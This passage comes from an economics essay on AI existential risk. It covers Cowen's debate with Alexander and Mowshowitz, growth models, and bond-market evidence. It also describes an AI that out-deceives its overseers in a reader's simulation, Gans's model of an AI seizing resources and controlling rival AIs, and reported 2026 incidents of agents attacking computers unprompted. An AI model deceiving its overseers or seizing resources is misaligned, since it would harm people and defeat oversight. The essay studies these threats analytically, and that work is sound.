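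An employer could still affect which questions he asks and which answers get published. The first large test of this is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, which Anthropic published in September. They calculate how three AI scenarios would affect the American economy by 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. In the mildest, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme, it is 32% higher, almost one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

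Those numbers are unflattering for a company that sells AI, although a company can also use dramatic numbers to advertise its AI's power. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, pointed out the less alarming result that workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive a smaller share of a much larger economy. But wages in the exposed occupations end 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in the others end 34% higher.

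The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, an omission noted in its introduction. Korinek's models from before he joined the company also left them out, which weakens any suspicion that the company influenced the choice. The omission matters more in this paper because Jones, a co-author, had spent three years putting extinction into growth models.

Anthropic has told critics that its institute can use information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have, and that it will report candidly what it learns. This advantage may be small when studying job losses. Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead economic research at OpenAI, told Tiku that records of workers' chats won't show whether an employer is about to replace them, but that watching a company redesign its work would. The scenarios in Korinek's paper roughly span the range of published predictions, which any economist outside Anthropic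 could have read.

Access should help Korinek most with the question he now considers decisive, whether AI that does AI research can set off a growth explosion. Only the companies can measure how much their current models speed up the development of new ones. That figure is also commercially sensitive, and a high one would alarm regulators. Outsiders can already change the September paper's assumptions in an online tool and see the results. They would need a similar way to examine the companies' measurements of research speed to tell whether access had informed Korinek's judgement or biased it.

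## Why did Tyler Cowen accept powerful AI but not the case for doom?

Tyler Cowen agrees with Korinek that AI is becoming extremely capable. By spring 2023 he was using ChatGPT more than Google, and in April 2025 he said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. But he expects it to change the economy slowly, and he has never treated human extinction as likely enough to justify holding AI back.

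Cowen started out as a sceptic. *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes a talk he gave at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In it he described the fear that AI "may pulp us into paperclips", an allusion to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because it has no other goal. He was interested in how a charitable movement known for fighting malaria had come to worry about this.

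### The argument of March 2023

Three months later Cowen set out his position on Marginal Revolution in "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history". The Free Press, an online newspaper, republished the essay that May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023).

Cowen begins by arguing that most living Americans have always been able to count on their country's dominance, which kept them physically safe, and on the absence of truly radical technological change. He thinks AI now brings such change, and that the fate of Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance. In his view, people who have spent their lives in this bubble "outside of history" are badly prepared for both, and most of their reactions to AI, hopeful or gloomy, are ways of coping.

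He then argues that nobody can foresee where a technology like AI leads. The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps contributed to the religious wars of the seventeenth century. No one in Gutenberg's day predicted any of this, yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose the press. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely.

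Cowen also thinks that long discussion makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to destroy than to create. People can describe everyone dying in one step, but to describe society adapting they have to explain how law, work, politics and much else will fit together, and the longer they try, the less plausible it sounds to them. He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

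Cowen expected critics to object that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that nobody could stay on the ground, because the old stability was ending with or without AI. The choice was whether to get something in return for the upheaval. He thought AI offered cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership, while waiting might mean facing a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no hope of an international agreement, since governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

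Cowen still supported constructive work on alignment and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

Cowen argues in the essay that extinction is unlikely, and that nobody can stop AI and nobody should try. Someone could accept either claim without the other. His critics mostly disputed the claim that extinction is unlikely.

### Alexander's starship

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had criticised Acemoglu in 2021, answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summed up Cowen's reasoning as the claim that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless just because they couldn't say what would happen.

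Alexander tried three stronger versions of Cowen's argument. The first is that inventions have almost never threatened to wipe out humanity, so the starting estimate should be close to zero. But someone could equally start from the cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, and get a figure close to 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures. This argument holds only if all hundred are equally likely, and anybody can lower the figure by inventing more pleasant futures. The third is that a danger without proof should be given a probability of zero. Alexander compared this with doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet looked.

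He put his own estimate at 33% and complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%. He added that in total ignorance, the probability of any statement should be 50%. That rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios. Extinction gets a probability of one half if the only other option is survival, but one third if survival is split into a worse world and a better one.

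The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a better reply in *Response to Tyler Cowen*. He accepts radical agnosticism for ordinary technologies and for the early effects of AI, but not for machines that think better than people. Once human intelligence no longer decides what happens, he argues, most outcomes are bad for humans whatever the details. Suppose there are 1,000 detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1%. Each is a distant possibility, as Cowen says, but if people permanently lose control in 300 of them, the risk of losing control is 30%.

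Mowshowitz has to show that the number is nearer 300 than three, and uncertainty alone cannot establish that either. But his point does show that "extinction is unlikely" doesn't follow from "every scenario is unlikely". One of his readers noticed that radical uncertainty should move everybody towards the middle, making pessimists such as Yudkowsky more hopeful and Cowen more worried.

Weitzman's work on climate had already given economists a reason to doubt that uncertainty is reassuring, since it makes extreme outcomes more probable.

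### Cowen's answer

Cowen replied the same week in *Thursday assorted links* (2023) and called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He said that Alexander had ignored historical reasoning, Hayek, and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty where people cannot put probabilities on the outcomes. Hayek argued that no single mind can gather enough knowledge to plan or predict a whole society.

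Knightian uncertainty would explain why Cowen gives no number. But it doesn't support his description of extinction as distant, which is also a judgement of probability. Nor does it clearly favour going ahead. Economists who model such uncertainty often assume that people judge each option by its worst plausible outcome, and the worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction. Cowen could answer that holding back also has terrible outcomes, such as a war that a weakened America fails to deter. He would then be arguing about relative dangers, which he had wanted to avoid doing on his opponents' terms.

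The rest of his reply, on policy, was stronger. Alexander had joked that American society is very good at strangling innovation and should for once put that talent to good use. Cowen thought this misread the politics. Chatbots were hugely popular, cheap to run and useful to business and the armed forces. Several institutions already had them, and ordinary people were not repelled by them as they were by human cloning. He reported "remarkably little panic about AGI in DC". He thought the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, was unlikely to change what China could do in the medium term and might even speed up its progress, and that openly available models made a ban even harder.

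Cowen also asked how anyone could make AI safer before seeing more progress. In 2026 Amodei made the same point about 2023 but drew the opposite conclusion about the present, because the models had since become good enough to study. Cowen's argument is therefore a reason to postpone a slowdown, and it weakens as the systems improve.

Cowen complained that the people behind the call for a six-month pause came from too narrow a group, and asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were. When Yudkowsky proposed that governments should be ready to bomb rogue data centres, Cowen suggested that an argument with that conclusion needed "a rather radical reexamination" of its premises. An ugly conclusion can be a good reason to reconsider someone's values, but it's poor evidence about how a machine will behave. But Cowen was right to ask whether air strikes, perhaps on Beijing, would lower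 existential risk at all.

Alexander noted in *Open Thread 270* that he had responded in turn and that part of the dispute was whether he had understood the original essay, but neither persuaded the other.

### "Show us your models"

Within weeks Cowen had found a more specific objection. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (April 2023), he discussed a paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who put the probability of doom above 80%. Hendrycks argued that competition among AI systems would probably favour the machines over people. Cowen called him "a serious person" but could not see why Hendrycks found his own paper so convincing. He noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models of competition, and asked why Hendrycks had not built one for AI before reaching such an extreme conclusion.

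In a May conversation with Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk, Cowen said he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end", according to excerpts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Covid and climate change both had many such models, some of them fitted to data. He did not insist that people like those models, but he wanted those worried about AI to publish their assumptions so other scholars could dispute them, instead of complaining that no one had listened for 20 years.

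Cowen's demand for a model is in tension with his essay. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, equations will not help, and Cowen had offered no model of the printing press or of a prosperous future with AI. He asks more of the pessimists because they want restrictions. The episode description that Cowen (2023) reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* says that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk. On that view, the people who propose restrictions have to prove their case.

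Some LessWrong readers thought Cowen's request for a model was impossible to meet. One of them, commenting on *Tyler Cowen's challenge*, imagined being asked ten million years ago for a model showing that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and nobody could have predicted spears from trends in the data.

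Another saw a part of the problem that could be modelled. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, and their number grows explosively until they cover the ore. A compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, can also be used to improve itself, but the gains soon run out. Whether AI that improves AI behaves like the miners or the compiler depends on how much ability each extra unit of effort adds. Korinek and his co-authors have since modelled feedback loops of this kind, though to study growth rather than extinction.

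A third reader built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses when the AI becomes better at deceiving people than they are at overseeing it. He sent it to Cowen, who by the reader's account agreed that it was cool but not evidence. Cowen evidently wanted equations that somebody could check against the world.

*A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a post from about a year later, acknowledges that people worried about AI had mostly ignored the challenge. One reason it gives is that a model with enough free choices can produce any answer.

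### Whether Jones met the challenge

Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, published in a refereed journal in 2024, meets half of Cowen's demand. It states every assumption, and other economists have changed them and recalculated the results. But Jones assumes a yearly chance of extinction without showing how extinction would happen. If a reader sets that chance to zero, the planner in the model never switches the AI off, and nothing in the equations shows that zero is wrong.

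The later models have the same gap. Growiec and Prettner do not derive the chance that a system that takes over will have bad goals, and Gan takes his 75% risk of losing control from the AI Futures Project. These economists work out what follows from a given level of danger, but they don't explain where that level comes from, which was Cowen's question.

In Cowen's comparison case, Covid, epidemiologists could count how many people each patient infected and project the spread from that. The equivalent for AI would be data on how often a system of a given ability pursues goals that nobody gave it, how that changes as systems improve, and how often people catch it in time. Almost no such data existed in 2023. The break-ins of 2026, in which AI agents attacked real computers without anyone asking them to, are a start, but they don't yet show how the frequency or the damage will grow.

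The other half of Cowen's challenge, peer review, is harder to meet than he suggested. In 2025 he linked to a critique of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles", and said that the project should have sent its work to a journal. Reviewers might well have caught the errors, but they only see a paper if an editor sends it to them. Growiec reports in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI* that seven journals rejected *The Economics of p(doom)* without review, including *Futures*, which specialises in studying the future, though he says conference audiences had received it well. Growiec isn't a neutral judge of his own paper, and journals reject most submissions. Even so, the shortage of refereed work on AI catastrophe is partly due to editors' choices, so it's weak evidence that the arguments are bad.

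### o3 and half a percentage point

Cowen's estimate of what AI could do kept rising. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, he wrote in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks, saying that he knew AGI when he saw it. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he conceded that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trip it up. But he wrote that "it wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics, and that he did not care whether people used the term AGI.

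Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for such models, called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). He complained that Cowen rarely mentioned other sceptics, and recalled that Cowen had once posted, then deleted, a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up. Cowen's method does have a weakness, since asking questions tests a system's answers in fields the questioner knows but gives little evidence of whether it could run a project for a month. But Jones changed his mind in the same way, after a single problem in growth theory whose solution he could check.

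In the same post, Cowen expected AGI to be "not much of a social event per se", because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. Three months later, he said in an interview that he used o3 every day and thought AGI already existed by the original definition, but that slow-moving institutions would limit the gain to about half a percentage point of GDP, according to a summary in TBPN Digest, *Tyler Cowen* (2025). The summary gives this as a quarterly gain, but that would be two points a year, which is hardly a limit, so he probably meant half a point a year. He also dismissed a widely cited study in which programmers worked about a fifth more slowly with AI tools, saying it had only 16 data points.

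An economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2% is 13% larger after 25 years. But that extra half-point is far below the growth of more than 10% that Korinek considers possible, which weakens Cowen's case for going ahead with AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* gives a stopping rule by which Americans should accept a yearly extinction risk of at most a sixth of the growth that AI brings. For half a point of growth, that is about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200. Growth alone therefore can't justify Cowen's position, which also needs the danger to be tiny, the medical and strategic benefits to be large, or a halt to be impossible.

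Slow institutions might also protect people if a dangerous AI needed their cooperation to do harm. A hospital that takes five years to approve a new system would not quickly give an AI control of its operating theatres. But an attacker can pick the weakest institution, as Jones's comparison of the economy with a chain implies.

### No retreat in 2026

In March 2026 Cowen published a monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. Marginalism, which economists began to adopt in the 1870s, is the idea that choices and prices depend on the value of one more unit. Jones's rule for switching off an AI applies this idea directly by weighing a little more growth against a little more danger. The monograph's last chapter is called "Why Marginalism Will Dwindle, and What Will Replace It?" *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a response on New Savanna,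 describes him as lamenting that the intuitions of the marginal revolution no longer seem to work in economics. In 2023 he had asked the pessimists for the kind of model that economists like to read. By 2026 he expected the reasoning behind such models to lose its place in economics. He saw this as another effect of powerful AI, and showed no sign of fearing the technology because of it.

That summer Cowen wrote another essay for The Free Press. A friend had asked him what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, and his answer was "Not much." He took the possibility of a financial bubble seriously. Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that Aschenbrenner founded, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, and Cowen thought one or more AI companies might go bankrupt. But he argued that a technology can survive and improve even when the people who invested in it lose their money. Amazon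 and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and builders kept building houses after the housing crash.

In 2023 Cowen predicted that governments would not stop AI. By the time of this essay, he thought a market crash would not stop it either. He may be right about both and still be wrong about the kind of slowdown Amodei proposed in September, which needs a handful of leading companies to agree on a pace but doesn't require anyone to give up the technology.

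In July 2026 Cowen signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a public appeal that Korinek helped to organise, according to Axios. It is about preparing for an economic transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. Someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility can sign that without changing his mind, though the speed it describes goes beyond Cowen's forecast of half a percentage point.

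Cowen has continued to describe the danger without putting a number on it. In an interview with the magazine *The Point*, quoted in the post *Tyler Cowen* on Stanford's Book Haven blog, he said, "I've never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". Someone could say that whether they put the risk at 1% or 10%. Jones's planner, who at a curvature of 2 accepts a one-time risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, would go ahead at 1% and refuse at 10%, so we can't tell from Cowen's statement whether he puts the risk above or below that limit.

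Cowen's position faced a new test on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on X that AI could end humanity. Forlini (2026) reported that the warning drew more than 150 million views within two days, and complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the risk. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading companies since 2023, none with the same effect on the public. Coxon's evidence was the sincere belief of people who build the systems. Cowen had distrusted that sort of evidence from the start, because he thinks intelligent people can argue themselves into expecting disaster.

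In a September column, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, Cowen again doubted that much could slow AI. By then he had another test for the pessimists. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, published two days after Coxon's post, Yglesias (2026) describes him as challenging them to say which investments their fears imply.

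## Do market prices show that catastrophe is unlikely?

Cowen's demand that pessimists name their investments draws on an argument that economists take especially seriously because it relies on what people do with their money. If investors thought that AI would soon kill everyone, or soon make everyone rich, they would have little reason to save, and interest rates would be high. In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low after inflation. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly wrong about it. Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) shared the essay with other economists the same month.

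### How hope and fear both raise interest rates

Suppose someone lends a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. The repayment is worth less to her than the same money today, for three reasons. She is impatient, and discounts next year at a rate ρ. There is a chance δ that AI kills everyone before the loan falls due. And if her consumption grows by a fraction g, an extra dollar will add less satisfaction than it does now, by an amount that depends on the curvature of utility, γ. Lending is just worthwhile when

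(1 + r) × (1 − δ) ÷ [(1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ] = 1.

For small rates this is close to

r = ρ + δ + γ × g.

If the rate is lower than this, everybody wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend, so it rises.

With 1% impatience, a utility curvature of 1 and the usual 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth, it is 11%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one percentage point, whatever the growth rate. At a curvature of 2, which Jones often uses, 10% growth would mean a rate of 21%. A very high rate could reflect either expectations of rapid growth or fear of extinction, but a low rate seems to be evidence against both.

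Uncertainty lowers interest rates. Suppose AI is equally likely to quadruple a worker's consumption over 20 years or to halve it, as it might if wages collapse in the way Korinek's model allows. On average, her consumption rises to 2.25 times today's level. If she were sure of that rise, she would want about 5% a year to lend. With the gamble, she would lend at 0.4%, because she would need the money badly if her wages fell.

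The risk of a disaster that people survive also lowers rates. At a curvature of 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone whose consumption has halved. A 1% yearly chance that everyone's consumption halves therefore lowers the interest rate by one percentage point, exactly offsetting the effect of a 1% yearly chance of extinction. At a curvature of 2, it lowers the rate by three points. Weitzman's Dismal Theorem rests on the same effect. Someone who fears that AI might cause a terrible but survivable catastrophe, and also that it might kill everyone, has no clear reason to expect high interest rates.

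The link between growth and interest rates can fail for another reason. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gave people more of what they already have, extra money would matter less to them. But AI might bring goods that nobody can buy today. Someone who expects a treatment in 2045 that adds 30 years to her life has a strong reason to save for it, however rich she expects to be.

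### Whether rates follow growth in practice

In November 2023 the essay became a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which tested the formula. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation, and some found little connection between growth and real rates. Chow and his colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation to measure real rates. For a larger group of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' expected inflation from the rates on ordinary bonds.

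When forecasters expected a country to grow one percentage point faster over the next ten years, its ten-year real interest rate was 0.2 to 1 point higher, with an average of about half a point. That corresponds to a curvature of about 0.5, which is within the range that Lashkari took from studies of the value of life. At that curvature, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise rates by four points instead of eight, which would still be easy to notice.

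The evidence is weaker for small changes. Revisions to growth forecasts accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in how rates moved. The paper has even less evidence on extinction. It cites a study of Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die soon, but a parent with AIDS can still leave money to a child, which would be impossible if humanity went extinct.

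Others drew more confident conclusions from the level of interest rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) noted that the one-year real rate on 10 May 2023 was 1.2%, and called this "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". A one-year rate mostly reflects the coming year, so it is poor evidence about the following 19. The 30-year rate, 1.6% on the same day, is more relevant, but it is also below the 3% that the formula gives for an ordinary future with 2% growth and no danger. Something else was already holding rates down, and economists who don't know what it was can't rule out that fear of extinction was also pushing them up a little.

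### Bond yields around model releases

One way round this problem is to watch how rates change when news about AI arrives, since slow forces such as an ageing population hardly change in a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this with US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It follows bond yields, the yearly returns buyers lock in, from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after.

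If investors had seen each release as a step towards either explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and after adjusting for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce results this extreme about 4% of the time. Over the full window it would do so 13% of the time, so the size of the lasting effect is less certain than its direction.

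Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive to separate releases that were good news about AI progress from disappointing ones. The typical forecast date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that brought it closer.

Taken literally, the formula gives strange results. At a curvature of 2, the average fall means that each release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in the chance of an extreme outcome adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would therefore have had to start in November 2022 with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or about 45% over 20 years, which is incompatible with the low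 rates of the time.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changing fears of extinction could explain all of the movement in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should move their prices in the same proportion. Instead, ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to protected ones, so some of the movement must come from what investors expect if people survive.

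Several economists have explanations that don't require pessimism about growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI enriches shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect their incomes to fall, as in the worker's gamble above. Ricardo Caballero proposes that the gains go to wealthy households, which save more of them and so push rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would bring the government more tax revenue and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US default did not clearly change around the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation.

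The kind of model may matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept under their own control but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in the title of Andrews and Farboodi's paper with "No". That was a fair reading of the paper's first version, in which they interpreted the falling yields as a sign of lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with it. Their results are consistent with investors expecting AI to matter a great deal without expecting everybody to be much richer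 soon. The results do little to show whether investors fear extinction.

### Rates up to 2026

Interest rates have nevertheless risen since the argument began. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimated the natural real rate, the level at which short-term rates settle once temporary shocks pass. Their four estimates rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

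By the formula, a new belief in a 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise rates by about as much. But most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, much of it before ChatGPT. Over the three-day windows around 26 AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

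Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI calls for higher or lower interest rates. Governor Michael Barr modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because he expects AI to increase productivity and the demand for investment. Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold prices down, which would allow lower rates. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compared the present with the productivity boom of the 1990s and concluded that real rates were lower than they would be if a lasting boom were coming.

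The calm in the bond market does not seem to extend to companies' spending. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred from the investments of the largest American technology firms that these firms expect very fast growth, though with great uncertainty. Firms may also spend heavily because they fear losing to a rival, and some of the money may reflect a bubble.

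Share prices are harder to interpret than either. Chow and his colleagues point out that governments might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, and that the company might not be on the stock market. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today.

### A bet that nobody can collect

Markets are good at gathering information because people who know something that others don't can make money from it. An investor who correctly foresees a growth explosion can borrow cheaply now, buy shares or land, and be rich when it comes, but one who correctly foresees extinction gets nothing. A contract that pays $100 in 2050 if humanity is extinct is worth nothing even if extinction is certain, because no buyer could collect. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives is as good as a guaranteed $100, because every buyer who is alive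 to care about the money gets it.

The interest rate only partly avoids this problem. People who fear extinction can spend their money now instead of lending it, but a few well-informed people can't push the rate to the right level. They profit, and so can make larger bets, only if other investors come to share their fear while there is still time to trade. So the rate reflects what ordinary savers fear much more than what the best-informed people know.

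Markets faced a similar threat during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Burdekin and Siklos, whom Chow and his colleagues cite, concluded from share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. The risk may have been small, but even an investor who put it at one in three had little to gain from selling. She would have had few uses for the cash after an attack, and would have missed the recovery if none came.

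### Cowen's challenge

Cowen rejected this defence in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026). He quoted the journalist Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw some chance that it would kill everyone. Chivers thought betting against shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replied that worriers could keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if the market crashes. He argued that most disasters would be preceded by a period of great alarm, when the owner could collect "well before everyone dies". Since few worriers buy the options, he suspected that deep down they don't believe things will be so bad.

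Whether the options are worth buying depends on how likely the buyer thinks extinction is. Suppose $5,000 buys options that pay $200,000 if shares halve within a year, which is a fair price if the chance of that is 2.5%. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1%, and thinks a crash would precede it half the time, would put the chance of a payout at 3%. She expects $6,000 back, and that small gain disappears if the seller charges a fifth more than the fair price. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 10% expects $15,000 back, so a decision not to buy would be much harder to explain.

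Even then, if the disaster caused extinction, the money would arrive shortly before it became useless. Cowen's options are good insurance against a catastrophe that people survive, but a much weaker test of whether somebody sincerely fears extinction. A person's sincerity is also no evidence of how AI will behave.

Yglesias replied in September that people worried about AI safety had mostly advised him to buy. They recommended shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and some suggested options that pay off if the whole stock market soars. He explained that they believe AI will become transformative and might then kill everyone, and that the first belief matters more to an investor. He considered the real opposite of the safety view to be the belief that AI is a bubble. He admitted that it was "a little embarrassing" for worriers that their portfolios look so much like the optimists'.

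Yglesias predicted that Cowen would not be satisfied, and Cowen had already ruled out such answers in August. Cowen regards owning shares as an easy bet that reveals little, because shares normally earn a return even for people who are wrong about AI.

The formula suggests a bet of the kind Cowen wanted, against long-term inflation-protected bonds. If real rates rise from 2% to 3%, a bond that makes a single inflation-protected payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value. Someone worried about catastrophe could sell such bonds short, by borrowing them and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, and would profit as soon as other investors became worried, long before any catastrophe. But an optimist who expects a growth explosion should make the same trade, so it would not separate the two camps. Yields also fell around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi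 studied, so anyone who made this bet just before each release would have lost money on average.

### How much danger a calm market could hide

Investors aren't certain, so it is useful to compare interest rates under different degrees of belief. To apply the formula to a 30-year loan, with 1% impatience and a curvature of 1, we average what the repayment would be worth in each possible future.

| What lenders expect over 30 years | Real interest rate |
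|---|---|
| 2% growth, no danger | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 3.4% |
| 10% chance of 10% growth, otherwise 2% growth | 3.3% |
| 50% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 5.4% |
| 50% chance of 10% growth, otherwise 2% growth | 5.1% |
| 10% growth for certain | 11.1% |

A 10% chance of a growth explosion barely moves the interest rate because lenders care most about the futures in which they will need the money. Those are the futures with ordinary growth, which still have a 90% chance of happening. A 10% chance of extinction has a similarly small effect because it makes the loan only 10% less valuable. A 5% chance, the median estimate AI researchers gave in one version of Jones's survey, would add less than 0.2 percentage points.

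Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. Since informed investors can profit from foreseeing growth, their doubts about a growth explosion deserve some weight, and they are a problem for forecasts like Growiec and Prettner's of 20% to 30% growth a year. Low rates are much weaker evidence against the smaller risks that matter for policy. The planner in Jones's model refuses 10% growth if it comes with a one-time risk of 4.9%, and his case for spending on safety starts at a risk of 1%. Either risk, spread over 30 years, would change interest rates by less than 0.2 percentage points, while rates have moved by more than one point since 2020 for reasons that economists can't explain.

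## Would a superintelligence have an economic reason to harm people?

Interest rates and the growth models don't show how likely a disaster is. A few economists have tried to work out whether the danger exists at all. They model a superintelligence as an agent with a goal and limited resources, and ask what it would gain by harming people.

### The paperclip maker's own problem

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, places the AI from Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment in a "jungle economy", a model with no law, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more material ends up owning everything.

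A new AI starts with no strength, though, and must use resources to gain it. It first robs the weakest person, whom it can overpower without using any, and then uses what it has taken to gain the strength to rob the next weakest. If that person owns 10 tonnes of steel and the AI must use 4 tonnes to gain the strength to take it, the AI comes out 6 tonnes ahead and continues. If the AI takes more than it uses at every step, people lose everything.

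Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in the task. A specialist in gaining power would become stronger than the paperclip AI and have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip AI's steel too. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem as the people who built it. It would make no paperclips if it switched the specialist on, so it leaves the specialist off and makes some with materials it gets by trading. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), a post on the blog Digitopoly, Gans takes comfort in the idea that people and machines are "all in it together".

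He raised the main objection himself. If an AI can improve without creating a separate one, and can hold itself to its original goal as it changes, the apocalypse becomes possible again. He could not say whether an AI could do this and urged AI researchers to find out.

Gans also wrote in the post that the AI would need to be 100% certain of keeping control, but that doesn't follow for an AI that simply wants as many paperclips as possible. If trading would get it 10 tonnes of steel and the whole world contains 1,000, it should switch on the specialist if it sees more than a 1% chance of keeping control. Jones's planner turns down such gambles because extra wealth is worth less and less to it, but this AI values the millionth paperclip as much as the first.

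Gans also assumed that some human would switch on a dangerous AI despite the risk. If there are many AIs, one of them might make the same mistake. And AI companies, which decide when to build a successor, wouldn't need the current model's consent. Gans published the paper in *AI & Society* in 2026, nine years after the first draft.

### Too valuable to threaten

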